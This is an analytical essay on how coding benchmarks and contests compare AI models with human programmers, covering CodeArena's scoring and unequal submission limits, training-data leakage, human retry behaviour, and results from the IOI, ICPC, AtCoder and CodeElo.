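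DMOJ, the software on which CodeArena runs, has its own points formula, and it fits much better. olympiads.ca's *Point System Rework* (2017) explains that an earlier system gave too much credit for solving large numbers of easy problems. The replacement takes a user's 100 highest-scoring problems, gives each one a smaller weight than the one before, and adds a bonus for the number of problems solved. The default values appear in a code change from DMOJ (2019):

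Points = s₀ + 0.95 × s₁ + 0.95² × s₂ + … + 0.95⁹⁹ × s₉₉ + 300 × (1 − 0.997^n)

Here s₀ is the user's score on their highest-scoring problem, s₁ is the score on the next, and so on, and n is the number of problems solved. Other users' results don't appear in the formula. The declining weights and the bonus make the first few problems a user solves add much more than later ones, which would explain CodeLlama-7b's high average.

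The formula reproduces the reported scores to two decimal places if the problems were worth 5, 3 or 1 points:

| Model | Problems solved | Values of the highest-scoring problems (up to 100) | Calculated and reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 232 | 73 at 5 points, 27 at 3 | 249.28 |
| GPT-4o | 228 | 70 at 5, 30 at 3 | 247.32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 190 | 56 at 5, 44 at 3 | 227.87 |
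| Claude 3 Sonnet | 23 | 2 at 5, 10 at 3, 11 at 1 | 56.17 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 16 | 5 at 5, 5 at 3, 6 at 1 | 50.38 |

This is a reconstruction that Du and colleagues do not confirm. The numbers of problems at each value were chosen to make the formula fit, so a single match could be a coincidence. Five exact matches are much less likely to be coincidental, particularly for the two weak models, which allow few combinations.

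If the reconstruction is right, one user's extra tries could not have lowered another user's points in July 2024, and human solutions had no effect on the models' scores. Extra tries could still have raised a user's own score and moved others down the ranking.

The cause of the later changes is less certain. Du and colleagues report that the open models' Dynamic Points fell between July and November 2024, and that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's fell most. Under DMOJ's formula, a user does not lose points when others solve problems, so Du and colleagues may have introduced the shared formula after July, or removed problems or changed their values.

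### Leaked problems

Du and colleagues also use shared points to deal with problems that have leaked into training data. A model can solve such a problem from memory, often on its first try, so the single-submission rule doesn't prevent this. They argue that even widespread leakage has "minimal impact" on the results, because when every model solves a problem, each gets only a small share of its points.

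The argument works when nearly all the models have seen the problem. Suppose that the models that have seen a 5-point problem solve it and the others fail:

| Models out of ten that have seen the problem | Challenge Score of each | Lead over a model that has not seen it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.5 | None to compare |

When nine of the ten models solve a problem, sharing reduces their unfair lead from 5 points to 0.56. When all ten solve it, sharing doesn't change the models' order, since the problem adds equally to every score with or without sharing.

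When only one model has seen a problem, dividing each problem's points among its solvers makes the leaked problem more valuable relative to the others. Suppose that this model solves the leaked problem and fails nine others that all nine of its rivals solve. It gets a Challenge Score of 5, and each rival also gets 5, from 5/9 of a point on each of nine problems. The ten models tie, although the first has a pass rate of 10% and the rest have 90%. Efficiency Scores would break the tie in the rivals' favour, since the rivals would average about 5 points each for speed and the first model would get 1.

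This case is realistic because developers train their models on different data and at different times. The formula gives the maximum reward both to a model that remembers a solution and to one that worked out a hard problem. Including human solvers in the count would help if many people had solved the leaked problem. With 48 human solutions, the model would get 0.10 points instead of 5. But this would also cut the reward for a model that had worked out the solution.

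Even if every model had seen the problem, one that had memorised a particularly fast solution would still gain from the leak, because accepted programs also earn points for efficiency. Among ten accepted programs with different runtimes, the fastest gets 1 point for efficiency and the slowest gets 0.1. That gap of 0.9 is larger than the 0.5 points that each model gets for solving the problem.

Du and colleagues report no test of their claim about leakage. They could have compared the rankings on old problems with those on problems published after the models' training, both with and without shared points. They found that acceptance rates hardly differ between LeetCode's difficulty levels, which may be a sign of leakage, because a model that has memorized the answers solves hard problems as easily as simple ones. It could also mean that the levels reflect what people find difficult and that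 different problems are hard for models.

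## Why human solvers are allowed unlimited tries

Du and colleagues do not explain why CodeArena lets people submit as often as they like, so any defence of its unequal limits has to combine their remarks with assumptions they probably made.

### The argument premise by premise

One could argue that CodeArena should limit attempts by models but not by people. Its ranking compares models with each other, and a script can submit thousands of a model's samples, so without a limit the ranking would reward repeated attempts. People work slowly and think about each failure before trying again, so their extra tries pose less of a risk. Those tries also add programs to a collection that researchers want.

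| Premise | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| People make few tries, and each one costs them time | Inferred |
| People think about the last verdict before they try again | Inferred; Du and colleagues say only that LeetCode's feedback lets users refine their solutions |
| Models can produce samples cheaply by the thousand | Partly stated, in the concern about "excessive or irresponsible submissions" |
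| Human solutions are valuable data | Stated, but not as a reason for unlimited tries |
| The ranking mainly compares models | Implied by a leaderboard that lists only models |

The premise that samples are cheap is the best supported, since Xu and colleagues ran a model up to 20,000 times on a problem for about a dollar. The claims about people are harder to check.

### How many tries people make

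*CodeNet* (Puri, Kung and colleagues, 2021) contains the largest public record of human submissions, with 13,916,868 submissions to 4,053 problems from two Japanese judges, AIZU and AtCoder. The judges marked 29.5% of the submissions as wrong answers and accepted 53.6%, or about one in every 1.9. This acceptance rate seems to support the idea that people need few tries.

However, an acceptance rate is the share of submissions that pass, not the share of people who solve the problem. Suppose ten people work on a problem. Four pass at once, three pass on their third submission, and three give up after two failures. Seven of their 19 submissions passed, so the acceptance rate is 37%. But 40% of the people solved the problem on the first try, and 70% solved it eventually. Researchers could calculate both of these rates from CodeNet's anonymous user numbers and submission times, but Puri and colleagues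 report neither.

Acceptance rates also depend heavily on the setting. In a university course on the programming language Prolog, only 1,680 of 7,201 submissions passed all the tests, according to *What Bugs Do Prolog Students Write?* (2026).

The number of submissions per person varies just as much. *Teaching Python programming with automatic assessment and feedback provision* (2015) describes an assessed exercise on which 314 of 423 students submitted once, 64 twice and 45 three or more times, though resubmitting could not change their marks. In *Enhancing Programming Error Messages in Real Time with Generative AI* (2024), 42 students averaged 6.4 submissions on a single problem, and one made 24. In *Identifying Student Profiles Within Online Judge Systems Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Rico-Juan, Sánchez-Cartagena and colleagues studied a course in which students could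 submit as often as they liked before the deadline and usually kept their best mark. Roughly 90 students made about 2,500 submissions on two assignments, or about 28 each. *Predicting student performance using data from an auto-grading system* (2021) reports the highest count, 211 submissions on one task.

Many people stop long before that. *Automated Feedback Generation for Competition-Level Code* (2022) examined 5,597 incorrect Codeforces submissions and found that 52.2% came from programmers who never submitted a correct solution.

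People's tries are few only compared with the number a model can make. When Li and colleagues removed the submission limit in one of their simulated contests, AlphaCode made 345 wrong submissions before it solved a problem with a difficulty rating of just 800. A person could in principle do the same, but it would take hours.

### What people do after a failed verdict

The assumption that people learn from each verdict has weaker support. *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Granting Multiple Tries* (Kortemeyer, 2014) compared four semesters of a university physics course in which the limit on homework tries was 10, 12, 20 or 99. After the first one or two tries, the chance of success on the next one stayed roughly constant in the semesters with the three lower limits. Kortemeyer concluded that students were not learning from their failures. Students eventually solved 98.0% of the problems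 when they had 10 tries but only 91.8% when they had 99, mainly because more of them gave up.

Different instructors taught the semesters, so the number of tries may not explain the whole difference. A constant success rate can also hide some learning, because the strongest students solve the problem early and later tries come from a weaker group. And physics students learn little from being told that a number is wrong, whereas a programmer who sees "time limit exceeded" at least learns that the program is too slow.

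Studies of programmers also show mixed behaviour. In *An Investigation Into Secondary School Students' Debugging Behaviour in Python* (2025), 75% of the students repeatedly ran faulty programs without changing them, typically less than half a second apart, and 45% undid corrections they had already made. These were runs on the students' own screens, not submissions to a judge. *Probeable Problems for Beginner-level Programming-with-AI Contests* (2024) describes a small contest in which teams made a second submission 12 times. Only two of these fixed an error in the first. One of the successful teams had noticed that a "less than" sign should have been "less than or equal to", which is the kind of correction the argument assumes.

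Some people submit repeatedly to try one option after another. *Analyzing the Quality of Submissions in Online Programming Courses* (2023) describes a student who submitted a short program 47 times, mostly to remove formatting warnings. Others rely on the judge to check their code. Wasik and colleagues observe that users usually test too little before submitting, and that some of their programs do not even compile.

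Amin, Watanobe and colleagues (2026), in *Revision-Aware Success Prediction from Multi-Attempt Programming Trajectories*, looked for signs of progress in contestants' submissions. They trained software to predict whether a contestant would soon succeed, and found that adding the previous one or two versions of a program did not consistently improve the predictions over using the current version alone. The contestants may still have learned from earlier verdicts, since the current program would already reflect what they had learned. The contest also allowed AI tools, so the submissions partly reflect the work of models.

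### Whether models now revise as people do

A model that starts afresh on every try does not use the last verdict, which would once have been a clear difference from people. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how far this difference still holds by giving models five tries at each problem and comparing independent tries with tries in which the model saw its earlier programs and some feedback on them.

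On two sets of short Python problems, the least informative feedback was only a notice that the program had failed, which is close to an ordinary judge's verdict. Compared with independent tries, this notice raised the five-try pass rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 17 to 26 percentage points, but it changed the rates of DeepSeek V3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder Flash by at most 3.3 points. Sonnet never returned exactly the same program when revising, while Qwen3 Coder Flash did so in 48% of its revisions, much like the students who kept rerunning faulty code.

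Feedback can even make a model solve fewer problems. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave small models up to eight retries on 378 Python problems. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 74.9% when it started afresh each time, but 68.8% when it saw its failed program and the test output. Models that saw their failed program often wrote nearly the same one again. The disadvantage shrank as models improved, and at 7 billion parameters the two methods were about equal.

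The type of problem matters too. *InteractBench* (2026) uses problems in which a program must query the judge to discover hidden information, and five rounds of revision solved fewer of them than five independent samples. Revision did better in *AuXSpec* (2026), on the related task of writing formal specifications for contest problems. A model trained to make repairs and given detailed feedback succeeded on 82.7% of the problems within 16 tries, compared with 61.3% for 16 independent samples.

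The test closest to CodeArena's situation comes from *A-ProS* (Tabassum, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), which used a live judge. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote programs for 167 problems from the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) and submitted them to Codeforces. After each failure, a second model suggested fixes. GPT-5 solved 39 problems with its first submission and between 85 and 90 within four, depending on the second model.

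Part of that gain would have come from extra tries alone. Tabassum and colleagues attribute it to the system's memory of earlier failures rather than to repeated sampling, but even their comparison system without memory received the last verdict and the suggested fix. They did not test four independent samples. On these problems they also used a highly rated Codeforces account that showed the hidden tests a program had failed and the expected outputs, which is much more help than most people get from a verdict.

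The ability to learn from a verdict no longer distinguishes people from models. Sonnet 4.6 does this well and Qwen3 Coder Flash does it badly, and students vary in the same way. If this ability justifies extra tries, it justifies them for some models too. The remaining difference is that a script can submit thousands of programs and a person cannot. That is a good reason to limit models' tries, but a limit of ten would be enough to prevent mass submission.

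A limit of one doesn't prevent revision anyway, because a model can revise before it submits. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a model called Arbiter to examine a program without seeing the hidden tests, predict the verdict and describe any fault it suspects. They tried it on the 12 hardest of their problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad, starting with programs by OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B that averaged 12.8 points out of 100:

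| How GPT-OSS-120B revised its programs | One further submission | Up to eight further submissions |
|---|---|---|
| With the judge's feedback | 20.5 | 35.5 |
| With Arbiter's verdicts and diagnoses | 32.8 | 39.1 |

With Arbiter, one submission scored nearly as well as eight submissions with the judge's feedback. The comparison did not control for computation, so some of Arbiter's advantage may come from using more of it.

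### One group with two pass rates

The main objection to unequal limits is that they bias comparisons in favour of people. A model's pass rate is the share of problems it solves on its first submission, while a person's is the share they eventually solve.

*Right or Wrong* (2024) reports first-try and eventual success rates for beginners answering software-modelling exercises. A tool checked their answers automatically, and they could keep submitting until they succeeded or gave up. Their first submission was correct in 31.23% of cases, and they eventually got a correct answer in 67.38%. Under CodeArena's rules, this group would score 31% on a model account and 67% on a human account.

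Now suppose a model solves 50% of the same exercises with its only submission. A table that mixed the two kinds of account would put the beginners 17 points ahead, although they were 19 points behind on first submissions. The model might also have improved with more tries, as GPT-5 did:

| Solver and task | First submission | Eventually |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners, modelling exercises, until they stopped | 31% | 67% |
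| GPT-5 with DeepSeek-R1's suggestions, ICPC finals, up to four submissions | 23% | 54% |
| GPT-5 with DeepSeek-R1's suggestions, Codeforces, up to four submissions | 21% | 41% |

The rate at least doubles in every row, so unequal attempt limits can give an advantage of that size. The rows don't show which solver is better, because the tasks differ.

People's freedom to choose problems can also lower their scores relative to models'. CodeArena calculates the pass rate by dividing the number of problems solved by the number on the platform. A person who tries 20 of 256 problems and solves them all gets 7.8%, while a model's operator can easily run it on the whole set. If the platform divided by the number tried instead, the same person would get 100%, perhaps by picking easy problems.

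The rule can be defended as a way to protect comparisons among models. This defense works for the July 2024 leaderboard, which listed no people. But the unequal limits are harmless only while people and models aren't compared with each other, and protecting comparisons among models doesn't justify giving people unlimited tries. The defense also fails if people's later successes reduce the models' Dynamic Points.

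Ranking models without retries can also understate the differences between them. On one of the problem sets in *Seq@K*, the best and worst models were 10.8 points apart with five independent tries and 51.7 points apart when they could see which tests had failed. The larger gap matters to a programmer who plans to send error messages back to the model.

### Comparing first submissions with first submissions

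The simplest remedy is to count only each person's first submission to a problem. CodeArena stores all human solutions, so it could calculate this without changing anyone's limit. People could keep practising, and their later successes would be reported separately.

The comparison would have to use the same problems for everyone, because first-try success rates can vary widely between problems, even within one course. In *Trajectories Through Parsons Problems* (2026), students had to put jumbled blocks of code in the right order. On the second problem, 56.6% succeeded on the first attempt, but only 28.3% did on the third, largely because of one tempting wrong block.

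First submissions from an account with unlimited tries would also tend to understate what people can do. Someone who can resubmit without penalty has little reason to check a program carefully, whereas a model's operator knows there will be only one submission. Kortemeyer found that the success rate per try fell as the number of allowed tries rose, and suggests that students took each try less seriously. Extending that trend to a single try gives a success rate of about 67%, which he says is typical of exams, though the figure is rough because the trend rests on only three semesters.

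CodeArena could avoid this by letting people declare in advance that their first submission to a problem will count. That would give it a fair figure for human performance on those problems and still leave everything else open for practice.

### Human solutions as data and as leaks

The best positive reason for letting people keep trying is to collect more solutions as data, though Du and colleagues do not offer this as a reason. They mention two uses for stored solutions. A benchmark of program speed needs many solutions to the same problem to judge whether a new one is fast, and developers need pairs of problems and solutions to train models further.

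Unlimited tries make a collection of submissions more useful. If a person fails five times and then succeeds, the record contains five faulty programs and a corrected version, which is good material for teaching or testing program repair. *Codehacks* (2025) notes that researchers have built repair datasets from parts of CodeNet.

But wanting data doesn't explain why models must stop after one try. CodeArena could let a model keep submitting, store the later programs and score only the first. This would give researchers records of how models revise their programs without affecting the ranking.

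A public collection of solutions can also undermine the ranking. Suppose ten people each have a 2% chance of solving a hard problem on the first try and a 20% chance of solving it eventually. The chance that at least one correct solution enters the collection is 18% if each person gets one try and 89% if tries are unlimited. Once a solution is public, a developer may include it in a new model's training data, or an AI agent with internet access may find it during a test. Either way, the model can then pass with its one submission.

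Stored human solutions have already become training data elsewhere. *Codehacks* reports that parts of CodeNet went into CodeContests, which DeepMind used to train AlphaCode. People wrote those programs to solve exercises and contest problems on AIZU and AtCoder.

Du and colleagues present training on CodeArena's collection as one of the benefits, so such training would not be misuse. They also designed CodeArena to limit the effects of leakage, and the two aims conflict whenever a problem stays in the ranking after its solutions become public.

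CodeArena's first problems were already public, so the collection's new copies of their solutions probably added little to leakage. The risk is greater for new problems from sites such as LeetCode, which does not publish its users' submissions.

CodeArena could keep most of the benefit by withholding solutions until it retires a problem from the ranking. If it preferred to publish them immediately, it could record the date of each problem's first public solution and rank a model only on problems with dates after its training ended. The model would also have to work without internet access, because it could otherwise look up the solutions.

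## Contests that give people and models the same limits

A platform can avoid comparing a model's first submission with a person's tenth by applying one rule to both. It can give everyone the same number of submissions, charge everyone the same penalty for each failure, or stop everyone after the same number of hours. Each rule makes one thing equal and lets others vary:

| Rule | What it makes equal | What can still differ |
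|---|---|---|
| Same cap on submissions | The number of verdicts a solver can get | Programs written before each submission, hardware |
| Same penalty for each failed submission | The price of a failure | The number of submissions, speed, hardware |
| Same time budget | Hours on the clock | Programs written and tested in parallel, hardware |

Large contests usually combine two of these limits. The IOI has a cap and a time limit, while the ICPC finals have a time limit and a penalty. People and models also need the same information from the judge. The IOI gives a score for each part of a problem, which helps a solver much more than "wrong answer" does, so an extra submission is usually worth more there than at the ICPC.

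### One cap at the informatics olympiads

The IOI allows 50 submissions per problem. In 2025, OpenAI entered a system in an online track with the same submission cap and five-hour limit as the human contestants. It finished ahead of all but five of the 330 human participants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score* (2025). A year earlier, OpenAI's o1-ioi system had placed in the 49th percentile. The 2025 system combined several general-purpose models, none of them trained specially for the contest.

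In 2026 a system from the chipmaker NVIDIA outscored every contestant. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* reports that it scored 535.4 out of 600 on that year's problems. The best human score was 498.27, by Xu Qiwen of China, which *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (People's Daily Online, 2026) confirms. A gold medal required 361.12.

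NVIDIA ran the system during the contest, before the problems became public. Like the contestants, it had two five-hour sessions with three problems each, could run code locally but not use the internet, and could submit once a minute. However, it was not an official entrant, and the IOI did not supervise the run.

The system used a method called GenCorrect, which has five rounds of ten submissions per problem. A standard round has four steps:

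1. The model writes up to 200 programs. In the first round it sees only the problem statement.
2. The system discards programs that do not compile, then picks ten that differ from each other. It starts with the program that looks most complete and repeatedly adds the one least similar to those already chosen. It then groups the remaining programs around these ten and takes the most complete-looking program from each group.
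3. It submits the ten programs and receives a score for each subtask.
4. It records the best score so far on every subtask. The next prompt includes this record and a few earlier programs, and tells the model to choose one subtask that still has points left.

Suppose a problem has subtasks worth 20, 30 and 50 points. In the first round, one program solves only the first subtask and another solves only the second. The record is then 20, 30 and 0, so the model works on the third subtask in the next round. The system already has 50 points, because the IOI adds up a contestant's best results on each subtask.

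For the live contest, NVIDIA changed the last round. The model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, along with test inputs and a script to score the programs' behaviour on them. The system submitted the ten highest-scoring programs. Over all five rounds, it could therefore write 1,800 programs per problem and submit 50 of them.

Tests on the 2025 IOI problems show how much the submissions contributed. NVIDIA used two models, Nano-CC with 30 billion parameters and Ultra-CC with 550 billion, and reports average scores out of 600:

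| Submissions per problem | Nano-CC | Ultra-CC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a random sample) | 291 | 304 |
| 10 (one round) | 360.6 | 343.9 |
| 50 (five rounds) | 468.2 | 502.0 |

Ultra-CC would have reached that year's gold medal threshold of 438.3 with 50 submissions, but not with one or ten. The cap also changes which model is ahead. Ultra-CC leads by 13 points with one submission, trails by about 17 with ten, and leads by about 34 with 50. An equal cap can therefore still favour one kind of solver, in this case the model that made better use of the judge's feedback.

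Feedback and selection also reduced the number of submissions needed to reach a similar score. When NVIDIA instead scored 200 independent samples per problem and counted the best result on each subtask, Nano-CC got 461 points and Ultra-CC 505, about the same as with 50 submissions in GenCorrect.

The method gained less on the 2025 ICPC problems, where the judge reports only whether a program is correct. Ultra-CC solved an average of 9.0 of the 12 problems after the first round and 9.6 after the second, then stopped improving. NVIDIA attributes the smaller gain to the limited information in a yes-or-no verdict. The model also had less room to improve, because it had already solved three-quarters of the problems in the first round.

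### What the cap left unequal in 2026

NVIDIA's system and Xu Qiwen had the same limits on attempts and time, but the system had far more computing power, using as many as 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips at once. It could write 10,800 programs across the six problems. If these averaged the roughly 84,000 tokens that the model needed on the 2025 problems, the system generated about 900 million tokens in ten hours.

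NVIDIA stored its model's numbers at lower precision to fit more programs into the time limit. This made generation 3.7 times as fast but reduced the average score of a single program on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8% of the available points. A person under time pressure may also work less carefully, but cannot write hundreds of programs at once to make up for it.

NVIDIA acknowledges that the result compares systems under the same time and submission limits but not with equal resources. The score is still good evidence that a system of this size can beat the best contestant within the contest's rules.

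The system might not win every time. After the contest, NVIDIA ran its standard method five times on the same problems. The runs averaged 521.72 points and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so the lowest was about three points below Xu's score. The live system may have been somewhat better because it had a larger final round, which these runs lacked.

### Penalties at the university finals

A penalty lets contestants keep submitting after a failure, but it can lower their rank. At the ICPC finals, teams rank by the number of problems they solve, and penalty time breaks ties. Each solved problem adds the minutes until its solution was accepted, plus 20 minutes for each earlier failed submission on that problem. Failures on a problem that the team never solves add no penalty time.

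This penalty does little to discourage a stuck solver from submitting again. Penalty time only breaks ties between teams that solved the same number of problems, so a team that fails 30 times and then solves a problem still ranks above every team that solved fewer. A script could exploit this much more easily than three students who share one computer could.

OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 finals, while the best human team solved 11. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad as saying that the system solved 11 problems on the first submission and the hardest on the ninth. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025), GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote programs, and the experimental model chose which to submit.

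The eight failures would have added 160 minutes of penalty time but could not have affected the system's place, because no human team solved 12 problems. Under CodeArena's rule, the system would have solved 11, as many as the winning team from St. Petersburg State University eventually did. A fair comparison would also apply that rule to the team, whose first-submission score may have been lower than 11.

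Lin and Cheng (2025) report in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten of the same problems in a combined 677 minutes, which they say would have put it in second place. A commenter on a Codeforces thread by jonathanirvings counted 17 submissions for the ten problems, which means seven failed submissions and up to 140 penalty minutes. It is unclear whether the 677 minutes include the penalty. Gemini would rank second either way, because even 817 minutes would beat the 1,116 of the University of Tokyo, which also solved ten problems and came second in the standings listed by the contest archive CPHOF.

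Another commenter in the thread worried that a system could use repeated submissions to work out the hidden tests. Someone replied that each submission reveals little because ICPC's judge reports the type of verdict but not which test failed. The same person asked how many programs the systems had generated and whether they had tested them before submitting. Lin and Cheng write that several Gemini agents proposed solutions, ran tests and then improved their programs using all the attempts. OpenAI researcher Ahmed El-Kishky confirmed in an update to Willison's post that OpenAI's models could also compile and test code. Neither company's account gives the number of programs generated.

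The organisers' checks were also limited. According to OpenAI's statement in VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition show enterprise AI*, the official judge assessed its programs in the same way and at the same time as the human teams'. Lin and Cheng note that the ICPC confirmed Gemini's submitted solutions but did not validate the system or the process that produced them. The results are therefore strong evidence of which problems the systems solved, but weaker evidence of how much computation they needed.

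### CodeElo's eight submissions

The benchmark CodeElo combines a penalty with a cap. Quan, Yang and colleagues (*CODEELO*, 2025) built it to rate models on the same scale as human contestants on Codeforces. They used 387 problems from 54 contests between May and November 2024, and a script submitted the models' programs to Codeforces itself. The programs therefore ran on the same machines and against the same hidden tests as people's programs, but only after the contests had ended.

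Each model had up to eight submissions per problem. Each failed submission before a successful one reduced the score, as it does for people. For example, if a problem is worth 1,000 points and each failure takes off 50, a model that succeeds on its first try gets 1,000 points, and one that succeeds on its eighth gets 650.

Quan and colleagues applied no time penalty to the models because they assumed that a model would answer within the first minute of a contest. This was a reasonable simplification for most models in 2024, but it favours a slow reasoning model over people, who lose points for every minute they spend thinking. A system that needs hours for a hard problem would get the same score as one that solves it immediately.

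To turn a contest result into a rating, CodeElo first finds the model's rank m among the human participants. It then looks for the rating r that satisfies this equation:

m = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − rᵢ)/400))

Here rᵢ is the rating of human participant i, and the sum runs over all human participants. Each term is the probability that participant i finishes above a model rated r, so the sum is the expected number of people who finish ahead of the model. (The expected rank is one higher than this number, but the difference matters only near the two ends of the ranking.) The sum decreases as r increases, so a binary search can find the right value of r.

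Suppose a contest has 1,000 human participants, all rated 1500. A model that places 91st gets a rating of about 1900. If the same model solves the same problems but fails more often along the way, and the penalties push it down to 240th, its rating is about 1700. Its pass rate does not change.

Quan and colleagues see this as an advantage over pass@k, which gives full credit for a success on the last try. Their rating also gives more credit for hard problems.

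They stopped at eight because more submissions would have burdened Codeforces and slowed it for other users, and because they expected the benefit of further tries to shrink quickly. They concede that the cap may make the ratings slightly too low, since a human contestant can keep submitting as long as the penalty is smaller than the problem's points.

The results mostly support the second reason:

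| Model | 1 try | 2 tries | 4 tries | 8 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1-mini | 26.88% | 33.92% | 39.70% | 39.95% |
| Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview | 18.59% | 23.12% | 29.40% | 32.91% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.81% | 13.82% | 15.58% | 16.08% |

Going from four tries to eight added only about one problem for o1-mini. QwQ was still improving, gaining 3.5 points, so a higher cap would probably have helped it more. These models are long out of date, but the pattern suggests that no single cap is past the point of diminishing returns for every solver.

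With all eight tries and the penalties counted, o1-mini had a rating of 1578, better than about 89% of human participants. It solved 26.88% of the problems on the first try, but that figure alone gives no way to compare it with people.

### How much a rating depends on the set-up

A model's rating on the human scale can change a great deal with details that developers often leave out. DeepSeek first reported a Codeforces rating of 2,029 for its R1 model and later gave 1,530 for the same version. This discrepancy led Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) to measure, in *When Elo Lies*, how ratings change with the order of submissions, the choice of contests and chance.

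They collected 37 Codeforces contests from February to September 2025, which had 260 problems in total. Codeforces keeps its tests secret and limits automated submissions, so they built their own judge. A language model wrote difficult test inputs, and official solutions supplied the correct outputs. Together with the public examples, these made 13,691 test cases. The experiments used eight of the contests, two from each of Codeforces' four divisions, and five models: DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3-235B, MiniMax-M2, Kimi K2 and o4-mini.

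In the first experiment, Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of submission order by calculating every model's rating twice, once with the correct program always submitted first and once with it always last. If a model writes three programs for a problem and only one is correct, submitting that one last incurs two penalties that submitting it first would avoid.

The largest difference was 394 points, for Qwen3-235B in a single Division 2 contest. The maximum was 320 for o4-mini, 284 for MiniMax-M2 and 236 for DeepSeek V3.1. Typical differences were much smaller. For DeepSeek, the average was 17.4 points with three programs per problem and 70.4 with nine, because a longer list can contain more failures before the success.

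A good selector still helps when there is a penalty, and these numbers also measure how much best-of-n selection helps. A perfect selector would always submit the correct program first, and an operator who submits in random order would usually get a rating between the two extremes.

The choice of contests mattered even more. DeepSeek V3.1's average rating was 1,122 points higher in Division 2 (2070) than in Division 4 (948). Kimi K2's was 2388.5 in Division 1 and 1500.5 in Division 4.

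Surprisingly, these models did worst in Division 4, which has the easiest problems. This may be because many contestants solve nearly everything in an easy contest, so penalties decide the ranking, and the researchers submitted all the failures first. Quan and colleagues had tested weaker models and found that most got their highest ratings in Division 4. They suggest that a solver tends to do best in contests that match its level. An operator who can choose the division can therefore raise a model's rating.

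Results varied widely even within a division. DeepSeek scored 2242 in one Division 2 contest and 1898 in the other. Each division had only two contests, so part of the 1,122-point difference between divisions may come from the particular contests.

Zheng and colleagues ran each model three times on the same eight contests. MiniMax-M2's average rating was 1832.1 in the first run, 1503.1 in the second and 1483.1 in the third, a range of 349 points. DeepSeek's averages varied by 215 points, while Kimi K2's stayed between 1919.3 and 1948.3. In one Division 1 contest, DeepSeek solved one problem in one run and none in another, which changed its rating by 1,348 points.

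The paper concludes that direct comparisons of ratings are unreliable unless evaluators fix and report these settings. It recommends a standard submission order, a standard set of contests and several runs.

However, the largest figures are extremes from small samples, and a rating based on many contests is steadier. In CodeElo, most models' ratings had a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points from one contest to the next, but averaging over 54 contests reduced the uncertainty to about 50 points. Averaging does not remove the effect of submission order or choice of division, because an operator could make the same favourable choice every time. The tests that Zheng and colleagues generated may also have accepted some wrong programs, which would have made the ratings too high.

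### The same number of hours

On some tasks, a solver keeps improving a program and gets a score for how well it works. These tasks have no final verdict of right or wrong, so counting failed submissions makes little sense. Evaluators usually give people and models the same amount of time on them.

RE-Bench, which Wijk, Lin and colleagues published in 2024, was an early example. It had seven open-ended tasks in AI research engineering, and 61 human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at them. With a total of two hours per task, the best AI agents of the time scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

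Either side could therefore win under an equal time budget, depending on its length, because the agents produced something useful quickly while people gained more from additional hours. The 32 hours were also a total across separate attempts, of which only the best counted, so the longer budgets included some selection among attempts.

AtCoder's heuristic contests have since provided similar comparisons, with much larger groups of people. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* introduced ALE-Bench, a benchmark of similar problems. Sakana AI's agent placed 21st among about 1,000 people in a live contest in May 2025, and later won a four-hour contest with 804 human participants. Sakana AI attributes the win to the use of several leading models and a large amount of computation during the contest, neither of which a time limit restricts.

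The 2025 AtCoder World Tour Finals gave OpenAI's model and the human finalists ten hours for one heuristic problem. The model led early but lost its lead about midway and came second to Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho. This fits the RE-Bench pattern, in which people made better use of long time limits than models did. According to a second-hand account on SegmentFault, AtCoder gave all entrants identical hardware. The account probably refers to the machines for developing and testing programs, since a large language model needs much more powerful computers to run.

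By 2026 the extra hours were no longer enough for people to win. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), OpenAI won the two-day heuristic final even though the organisers had chosen a problem meant to suit human contestants. Psyho guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed that this was hard to predict.

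The next day, OpenAI also won the seven-hour algorithm final against 12 human competitors. Its system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). No human solved problem C or E.

Two hours into the contest, the system had not solved problems D and E despite several attempts. It solved D after about three hours and E later. With a two-hour limit, it would have solved only three problems. If the early attempts were submissions, it would also have failed D and E under CodeArena's rule.

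The system had no internet access. Borys Minaiev of OpenAI described it as one model with a little extra software that let it use more computation during the contest. The Decoder does not report how much computation the system used or how many programs it submitted. OpenAI sponsored the event, but its lead was far too large for a slightly favourable rule to explain.

### Which design supports a claim that AI beats people

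For claims about a complete system, rather than a model on its own, the best evidence comes from a live contest with new problems, an official judge, and the same time limit and submission rules for everyone. New problems rule out memorised solutions, the judge prevents disputes about correctness, and the human contestants have a strong incentive to do their best.

AtCoder's 2026 algorithm final comes closest to giving people and models the same limits. The contest was live, the opponents were among the best in the world, and the system solved two problems that none of them could. OpenAI's result at the 2025 ICPC finals is nearly as convincing. The system would have solved one fewer problem under a stricter submission rule, but doubts about selection or penalties don't change its lead of one problem over the best human team.

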